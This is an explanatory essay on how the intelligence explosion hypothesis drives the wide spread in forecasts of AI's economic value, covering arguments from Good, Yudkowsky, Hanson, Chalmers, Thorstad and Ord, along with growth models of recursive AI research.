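# The intelligence explosion as a source of variance in forecasts of AI's economic value

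## The hypothesis and the spread of forecasts

Published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will add to the economy over the next decade range from under 1% in total to tens of percent a year. One of the lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Many articles still quote a figure of about 0.7%, which comes from a 2024 version of the paper. His estimate for gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, is somewhat larger because AI also attracts investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. He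 has kept to that estimate, which Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* put at about 1.5% in October 2026.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is near the high end of the forecasts. Balsinde (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, a summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, gives Amodei's current projection as growth of 10–20% a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists people with higher expectations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of the essay "Situational Awareness", thinks growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" of world output, a rate at which output doubles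 about every 2.6 years.

These numbers come in different units, so the gap between them is easy to misread. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's older 0.71% estimate with a scenario of 18% annual growth from the economist Anton Korinek and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the ratio of annual rates is about 250, and even that compares productivity with GDP. The forecasts are easier to compare when applied to the same economy, one with output of 100 today that would grow by 2% a year without AI. After ten years, its output would be 122 without AI and about 124 with Acemoglu's 1.5% total gain. It would be 259 with growth of 10% a year, 619 with 20%, and 1,379 with 30%.

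The intelligence explosion hypothesis could account for much of this gap. AI companies already use their systems in the research that produces the next systems. If better systems speed up that research, the next improvement arrives sooner, and the one after it sooner still. Progress could then keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips, and AI far beyond today's could follow within a few years or less. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. But improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, in which case progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

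A small difference in the strength of the feedback can determine which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose AI capability, measured on some scale, takes a year to double the first time. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, capability doubles six times in nine years. If each takes 10% less time, it doubles twenty-one times in nine years and, mathematically, becomes infinite at year ten.

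This is why people who agree about today's AI can still disagree so much about its value. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu and Korinek both accept that AI already has an impact. But Acemoglu's forecast is conditional. He wrote in a 2024 column, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, that most effects within ten years must come from existing technologies and improvements to them, and that nobody can predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. The column's Hungarian edition (2024) includes his exception that the effects could be larger if AI revolutionises scientific discovery. When an interviewer asked him about general intelligence in Partridge's *No need to run from the robots*, he replied that if a company built it, "I'll probably have to rewrite my estimates." He doubts that anyone will within five to ten years. So a good part of his dispute with the high forecasters is about whether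 such advances will come that soon.

A forecast can also be high without assuming an explosion. According to AI Frontiers, forecasters also disagree about which tasks AI can do at all and how far regulation and institutional inertia will slow its adoption. In GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the simulated economy gathers enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. That result follows largely from the assumption that every task eventually becomes automatable, which Acemoglu would dispute for the coming decade.

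### Recursive self-improvement and stronger claims

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI feeding back into AI research, but people use it for quite different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, collected the definitions in a research note. Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic for fully autonomous improvement. The weak sense is the safest to adopt, in which recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that makes better AI systems, however strong the feedback is.

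Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase as a technical term and define four others instead.

- A **feedback loop** exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. A company whose models write code for training the next models has one. So do most technologies, since people use machine tools to make machine tools.
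- **R&D automatability** requires AI that can make technological improvements by itself, at least as good as those of human researchers and at equal cost. A company could reach this point and go on employing people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration** occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.
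- An **intelligence explosion**, in their strict sense, sends capabilities to infinity in finite time, as the shrinking doublings did at year ten.

Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the strict sense describes the behaviour of an equation. Many authors use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for a very rapid and self-sustaining rise in capability driven by AI's own research. A *software* intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

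The most common mistake is to assume that automation guarantees acceleration. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that a fully automated laboratory can still slow down. Acceleration can also begin before full automation if AI makes human researchers productive enough.

The outcome depends on how strongly each step in the loop responds to the step before. Economists measure this response as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a laboratory's output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its staff, then 1% more staff produces 0.5% more output, and the laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its output. Such a laboratory has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra researcher adds less than the last. Research also tends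 to get harder over time because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

A *bottleneck* is an input or task that limits the whole system because it is hard to replace and improves slowly. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, illustrates the idea with the O-ring, a simple component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger despite excellent engineering everywhere else. In research, suppose a project takes ten days of coding and ten days of running experiments. AI that codes a hundred times faster cuts the total from 20 days to 10.1, slightly less than double the pace. The gain would be larger if AI could also replace some of the experiments. Economists use the term *elasticity of substitution* for how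 easily one input can replace another.

Even if AI research accelerates, the economy might not grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check easily, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but slowly at most of what people are paid to do. They calculate, very roughly, that today's feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

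### Three meanings of volatility

Forecasts of AI's value can be volatile in three senses. Forecasters can disagree with one another, as Acemoglu and Amodei do. A single forecaster can give serious probability to very different outcomes. Forecasts can also change a lot over time as evidence comes in.

Forecasters can agree and still be very uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) reports a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Yet according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists also gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth a great deal. Within that scenario, their forecasts for the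 share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 range from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

A single model can also give a wide range. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) fit a model to the investment plans of large technology firms and get 5 to 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

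Inc. Russia reports that Acemoglu has kept his forecast even though AI models have advanced faster than he expected, because he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. Still, in his 2024 column he called the outlook "far more uncertain" than most forecasts suggest.

For a forecaster who updates consistently, width and revision have a fixed relation. Let X be the eventual outcome and I the evidence that will arrive in the meantime. Then

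Var(X) = E[Var(X | I)] + Var(E[X | I]).

The left side is the forecaster's uncertainty today, measured as a variance. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that will remain after the evidence arrives, and the second is the variance of the revised forecast. A wide distribution therefore implies large revisions if the evidence is informative. If forecasts regularly change by more than the forecaster's stated uncertainty allows, the stated uncertainty was too small.

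The width of a forecast distribution matters for valuation because it can pull the mean away from the median. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that, after a decade, AI will have left output 2% higher than it would otherwise have been, and a 10% chance that it will have left output six times as high. The *median*, the outcome in the middle of the distribution, is a gain of 2%. The *mean*, which weights each outcome by its probability, is a gain of 52%. If the chance of the extreme case drops to 5%, the median stays at 2% and the mean falls to 27%. A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the mean.

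Headline forecasts disagree partly because forecasters are reporting different kinds of numbers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Because this is a probability over some 75 years, someone could hold it and also accept Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten.

### Output, profits and welfare

"Value" can refer to GDP, to the profits and market value of firms, or to human welfare. Suppose a town buys 1,000 translations a year at $100 each. An AI service then offers them for $1 each, at a cost to its owner of 50 cents, and customers order 3,000. Spending on translation, which counts toward GDP at current prices, drops from $100,000 to $3,000. The AI firm makes a profit of $1,500. Customers save $99,000 on the 1,000 translations they already bought and get 2,000 more. If the translators find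 other work at similar pay, the town is much better off, and the AI firm's profit is a very small part of the gain. If they don't, much of the customers' gain is income the translators have lost.

Some evidence suggests that real gains follow this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and his coauthors, who asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The answers imply that consumer surplus, the benefit to users beyond what they pay, is well above the firms' revenues. Growth forecasts may leave this out. A table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists consumer surplus as "not discussed" for the Goldman Sachs forecast.

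The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include huge capital outlays, while understating how far AI raises productivity elsewhere. Heavy spending does not guarantee profit, either. Wachter and Wachter write that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment.

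What any kind of value is worth now depends on its date and its risk. *Discounting* accounts for the date by converting a future sum into its equivalent today. At 5% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now, and $100 due in thirty years is worth about $23, so an explosion in the 2050s is worth much less today than the same explosion in the 2030s.

*Risk aversion* is how strongly someone prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. Economists often write it as a coefficient γ and value consumption c at c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or at log c when γ is 1. The higher γ is, the less an extra dollar matters to someone who is already rich. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure gain that someone would value as highly as the gamble. If consumption moves with output, the certainty equivalent of the earlier gamble between a 2% gain and a sixfold rise is 52% with no risk aversion,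 the same as the mean. It is about 22% with γ at 1, and about 7% with γ at 3, the value that Wachter and Wachter use.

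## Arguments from first principles

Good made the argument at least twice. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and that it might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Later writers mostly quote the version of 1965, from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It comes down to five steps:

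1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one again, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good leaves step 4 implicit. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his date was wrong, but this doesn't refute his argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

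Step 3 is fairly strong. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work unless they had already reached the limit of what is possible. The step is weaker if the machine's ability comes mostly from vast amounts of computing power and data, since a better designer might then need more of both.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because each machine can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. If the first successor is 10% more capable, the next 5% more, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Good needs the further premise that each gain in ability leads to at least as large a gain in the next round, and he doesn't defend it. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*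 compares intelligence to a searchlight. For an explosion, each increase in intelligence would have to lengthen the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and the essay gives no credence to that assumption.

The speed of an explosion also depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Gains of 10% a round multiply capability a thousandfold after 73 rounds, which would take 146 years if each round took two years, but less than a year and a half if each took a week.

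### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's missing premise into a research question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gets when it uses its thinking to acquire more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

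Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round of fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium bricks would take k past 1, but Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do the same for AI.

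If k for AI is below 1, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If w units of work yield a return of ln w, 1,000 units yield 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises it to only 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001.

Yudkowsky draws his evidence against a fizzle from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each further gain in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection. He also argues that human history understates what an AI could do. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they couldn't enlarge, speed up or reprogram. An AI could do the equivalent of all three,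 so he expects its growth to far exceed anything in the human record.

The evolutionary evidence is suggestive but hard to convert into a value of k. Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection did not become a better designer as hominids became cleverer, so the fossil record contains no example of the feedback itself. At most, it shows how fast improvement got harder. Time is also a poor measure of effort, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger once tools and language made intelligence more useful. The evidence is also biased, because only a species whose intelligence had kept growing could ask the question. Yudkowsky devotes a section of his paper to this bias.

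His argument about brains is more secure. An extra way to reinvest can only help. But logic doesn't tell us by how much.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the *proportionality thesis*: a rise in intelligence always brings an equally large proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) gives a shorter version, which Yudkowsky quotes, that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these systems can design. If this is true, a 10% gain leads to another 10% gain, and so on without limit. If the rounds are also short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

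Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. His evidence for the thesis is a brief comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or "nothing of importance".

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A steep slope at one point on a curve is weak evidence about the slope much further along. But the thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to take AI far beyond people, not "always". How many rounds it will hold for is an empirical question that the Turing example can't settle.

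Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers himself noted a possible reply, which is that the argument works just as well if it is about design ability throughout. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. This objection is weak when applied to current AI, though it was fair for the machines of the 1940s. Ord lists AI systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and that help to write the code for their successors.

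### Many innovations, many firms

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one system could pull away from everyone else. He debated the question with Yudkowsky online in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson thinks progress comes from a very large number of small innovations, which many people and firms make and sell to or copy from one another. In one of his thought experiments, a company called UberTool uses its own tools to build better tools and plans to take over whole industries with them. Real companies all use tools to make tools, but they still buy most of what they need from others. Vinding similarly argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people build and improve each new tool with an enormous stock of other tools.

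Yudkowsky restates Hanson's position in terms of k, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the summary. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their earnings, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as if k were just above 1. One AI would be a tiny addition to an economy of more than seven billion people, so growth would rise gradually as AI took on more of the world's work.

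Yudkowsky replies that an AI could reinvest much faster than any firm. It could rewrite its own software, or buy access to far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Nothing in the economy has ever been able to do this, so he thinks past economic growth is a poor guide. But he doesn't show that one system could improve its own software enough to pull ahead of everyone else before it needed chips, data or ideas from outside. That depends on what share of the necessary improvements it could make alone, and neither man had a measurement of it.

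According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicts that an economy with human-level AI would take between a month and a year to double. Even doubling in a year is 100% annual growth, more than three times the usual threshold for explosive growth, so Hanson is not a sceptic about AI's economic value. His objection also has less force against a large population of AI systems that speed up one another's progress, a case that Yudkowsky's question explicitly covers. For someone trying to value AI, much of their dispute is therefore about who would own the gains and how much warning there would be.

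### Scarce ideas, physical limits and measures of intelligence

Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts the growth that Good expects afterwards. He rejects the hypothesis that AI will surpass people by several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Rapid growth also often fades. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors fitted an accelerating curve to world population that implied an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

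Ord replies to such examples that a curve can break down eventually and still describe much of the rise. Von Foerster's curve is a good reason not to extrapolate AI progress blindly, but we can't use it to predict where that progress will slow down. Thorstad also sets a much higher threshold than a forecast of economic value needs. AI could transform the economy by doing most paid work slightly better and more cheaply than people, without being a thousand times more intelligent than anyone. Thorstad considers weaker economic claims like this contentious but worth serious consideration, and sets them aside.

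His strongest objection is that good ideas become harder to find, which he supports with figures from medicine and computing. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18.

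These figures seriously weaken one argument for an explosion. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that AI capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, which would mean improvement was getting easier. In his model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If effort was rising steeply, the historical record doesn't support his assumption that it was roughly constant.

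Thorstad accepts that AI would cope better with the growing mass of knowledge that a researcher has to master, but argues that easy discoveries would still become scarce because the scarcity comes from the problem and not from the people working on it. That seems right, but the research workforce would also grow. If AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, and Ord shows that this can outweigh the scarcity of ideas even in a standard growth model with diminishing returns. If each improvement makes the next one 20% harder but adds 30% to research capacity, each round takes about 8% less time than the one before. If it adds only 10% to capacity, each round takes about 9% longer. Thorstad notes that several models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. The scarcity of ideas therefore can't determine whether an explosion would happen without a figure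 for how much capacity each improvement adds.

Bottlenecks may also limit an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky's general answer to obstacles is that an intelligent agent looks for ways around them, but this helps only where the slow part has a substitute. The tenfold limit follows from the nine-tenths figure, which is a guess. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

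Physical limits are certain to constrain AI progress at some point. Thorstad notes that the best chips already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But better algorithms don't require smaller transistors, and the physical limits may still be far away. Ord adds that AI might stall well below the limits of intelligence, for example because training data runs out.

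The time each round takes may matter sooner. In a simple model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI does the research behind faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that a process that advances in rounds can become infinite in finite time only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely in practice. Growth could still be fast if rounds had a minimum length. If every round in Solomonoff's model took at least a month, computers would be 64 times faster after four years and over 260,000 times faster after five. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the rounds got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

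Thorstad's last objection is that huge increases in computing power have bought only modest gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

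Ord's paper contains a good reply, at least for the games. Chess and Go ratings usually use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic in a player's strength, so every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Elo and odds are both natural scales, but a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo while its odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord says it has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. He cautions that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much sooner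 the next improvement arrives, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts show.

### How far argument can narrow a forecast

First-principles arguments can rule out certainty about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to one needs a premise that he didn't support, and diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent one. Ord's theorem also gives forecasters good reason to put very little weight on literally infinite growth, but an enormous range of possibilities remains.

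The range is wide because the outcome is sensitive to the strength of the feedback. Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles AI capability, and each later round yields p times as many doublings as the one before. If p is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − p) doublings. Capability then grows fourfold if p is 0.5, 32-fold if p is 0.8, and about a thousandfold if p is 0.9. If p is 1 or more, growth has no limit. So even if Thorstad is right that returns diminish, AI could still improve a thousandfold. A forecaster who can't tell whether p is 0.5 or 0.9 faces outcomes that differ by a factor of about 250, even after ruling out an explosion.

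The evidence in these debates tells forecasters little about p, the probability of an explosion. If a fact is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, it should raise a forecaster's probability from 10% to about 14%. The hominid record and the history of chip research look no more decisive than that, because people on each side can explain the other side's examples. Reasonable people can read these arguments and still differ several-fold in the probability they give to an explosion. To estimate it much better, they need measurements of how much research each improvement takes, how much AI adds to that research, and how long each round of improvement lasts.

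## Growth theory: when feedback accelerates and when it fades

Growth theory reduces the dispute about scarce ideas to two numbers: how much faster research goes with more researchers, and how much harder it gets as technology advances. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from a law of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Jones's law with AI researchers

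Call the level of technology A. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so a doubling of A means that the same result takes half as much computation. If L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, then A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because some of them pursue the same ideas at the same time. The exponent β is above 0 and reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves when A quadruples.

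So technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of human researchers grows too. If L grows steadily at a rate n, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β)n, so each doubling of cumulative research input brings λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. According to Ord, Jones's explanation for the exponential rise of technology was that better technology allowed the population to grow, and with it the amount of research.

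AI could add a much faster loop. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware H. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = HA. Substituting this into Jones's law and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ H^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, A keeps growing without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

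For example, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, so that r is 1.2. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which raises the growth rate by 52%. But ideas are now harder to find, which cuts it by 29%. The net effect is a 7% rise, so the next doubling comes a little sooner. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8. The larger workforce then adds only 32%, and the growth rate falls by 7%. (Readers who consult Ord should note that he writes r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, a different number that crosses 1 at the same point.)

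The step L = HA measures research effort only by quantity. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries that the assumption overstates what numbers alone can achieve. If only quantity matters, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and in his own model an explosion requires AI to both take on more kinds of research and become more efficient.

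### Infinity in finite time

Let g₀ be the growth rate at the start, when A equals A₀. Later, the growth rate is g₀(A/A₀)^(β(r−1)). Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives

A(t) = A₀ [1 − β(r−1) g₀ t]^(−1/(β(r−1))).

If r is below 1, the bracket keeps growing, and A rises as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run. As r approaches 1, the formula turns into ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero, and A becomes infinite at

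t* = 1 / [β(r−1) g₀].

No real system will reach infinity, because every computation takes at least one operation, which limits how efficient an algorithm can be. Like von Foerster's population curve, the equation could describe much of the rise even if it breaks down before t*. Ord adds that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above today's level, the curve might fit for only a short time but across an enormous range of capability.

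Accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity in a finite time, even in theory. It always does in Jones's law with AI researchers, because of the assumption that the speed of progress is a fixed power of A. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential forever, but capability would be finite on every date.

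### How a small difference in r becomes a large one

The table below is an illustrative calculation from these formulas, not a published forecast. Efficiency initially grows at a rate of 3x a year, an estimate by Anson Ho and his coauthors that Cunningham and colleagues also use. The assumed value of β is 0.5. Each entry is the total gain in efficiency since the start.

| Who does the research | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
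|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 2.4x | 7x | 14x | 29x |
| AI, with r = 0.8 | 2.8x | 17x | 80x | 550x |
| AI, with r = 1.0 | 3.0x | 27x | 243x | 6,600x |
| AI, with r = 1.2 | 3.2x | 55x | 2,900x | 1.5 billion x |

With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 9.1 years, so it has probably stopped being realistic by the last entry. The table also shows that feedback can matter a lot without acceleration. With r at 0.8, growth slows from the start, but after eight years efficiency is still 19 times what a fixed human workforce would have achieved.

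After one year, efficiency is 13% higher with r at 1.2 than with r at 0.8. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to detect that gap. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of recent progress across the whole process of developing AI, 3.5x and 10x a year. But the gap grows to a factor of 36 after five years and 2.7 million after eight.

The gap widens so quickly because an error in r compounds. When r is close to 1,

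ln(A/A₀) ≈ g₀t + β(r−1)(g₀t)²/2.

When r is 1, an error in the starting growth rate causes an error in the logarithm of the outcome proportional to the horizon t, while an error in r causes one proportional to t². Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the error caused by r, and the gap between outcomes for high and low values of r grows wider still once this approximation breaks down.

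The mean also moves away from the median. If a forecaster thinks that 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 are equally likely values of r, the median gain after five years is 243x and the mean is about 1,070x. After eight years, the median is about 6,600x and the mean is about 490 million. Almost all of that mean comes from the r = 1.2 case, in which the equation is about to fail, so it depends mostly on where growth would actually stop.

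The returns to research, r, determine whether growth accelerates, but how soon it does depends on β(r−1) and the starting growth rate. With r at 1.2, the time to infinity is 18 years if β is 0.25 and less than six if β is 0.8. Halving the starting growth rate doubles that time. So a forecaster could know r exactly and still be uncertain about the timing by a decade.

A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency makes the distribution much narrower. Suppose efficiency follows the formula until it reaches 1,000 times today's level, then stops rising. After eight years, it has reached 1,000x if r is 1.0 or 1.2, and 550x if r is 0.8, so the factor of 2.7 million shrinks to less than two. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about timing, since efficiency reaches the ceiling after 4.5 years if r is 1.2, 6.3 years if r is 1.0 and 9.1 years if r is 0.8.

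Over long horizons, the height of the ceiling can matter more than r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include the distance to the limits of software as a parameter of their model, along with the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to parallel work, and r. But estimates of this distance are mostly guesses. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, one author calls them "especially speculative". He accepts that a much wider range would be reasonable, and that this would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

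### Links that multiply and loops that add

In Jones's law with AI researchers, a 1% gain in efficiency produces exactly 1% more research effort. Real feedback has more steps, and some of the gain may be lost at each one. Cunningham and colleagues draw these steps as diagrams, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength, and if several paths lead from efficiency back to the discovery of new algorithms, they add the strengths of the paths.

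Their baseline diagram contains two paths. Efficiency affects discovery directly, because past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. It also raises AI capability, which contributes to further discovery. Write e(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, D for the speed of discovery dA/dt, and C for AI capability. Then progress accelerates if

e(D, A) + e(D, C) × e(C, A) > 1.

Jones's law with AI researchers is a special case. The direct path has strength 1 − β and the path through AI has strength λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

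Under the multiplication rule, small losses along the path through AI can make growth fade even when r is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 again, r is 1.2. But if a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capability by only 0.9%, and each 1% gain in capability adds only 0.9% to research effort, the path through AI has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49. Adding 0.5 for the direct path gives 0.99, just below 1, so growth slowly fades.

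Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version in which AI researchers improve the efficiency of running AI systems separately from the efficiency of training them. Better training produces AI that finds cheaper ways to run AI, and the cheaper AI labour then helps to improve training. Suppose a 1% gain in either kind of efficiency speeds up further progress of the same kind by 0.8% and progress of the other kind by 0.3%. Neither could accelerate alone, because 0.8% is less than 1%. But if both rise by 1%, each improves 1.1% faster, so together they accelerate. If the effect of each on the other were only 0.1%, the total would be 0.9% and both would fade.

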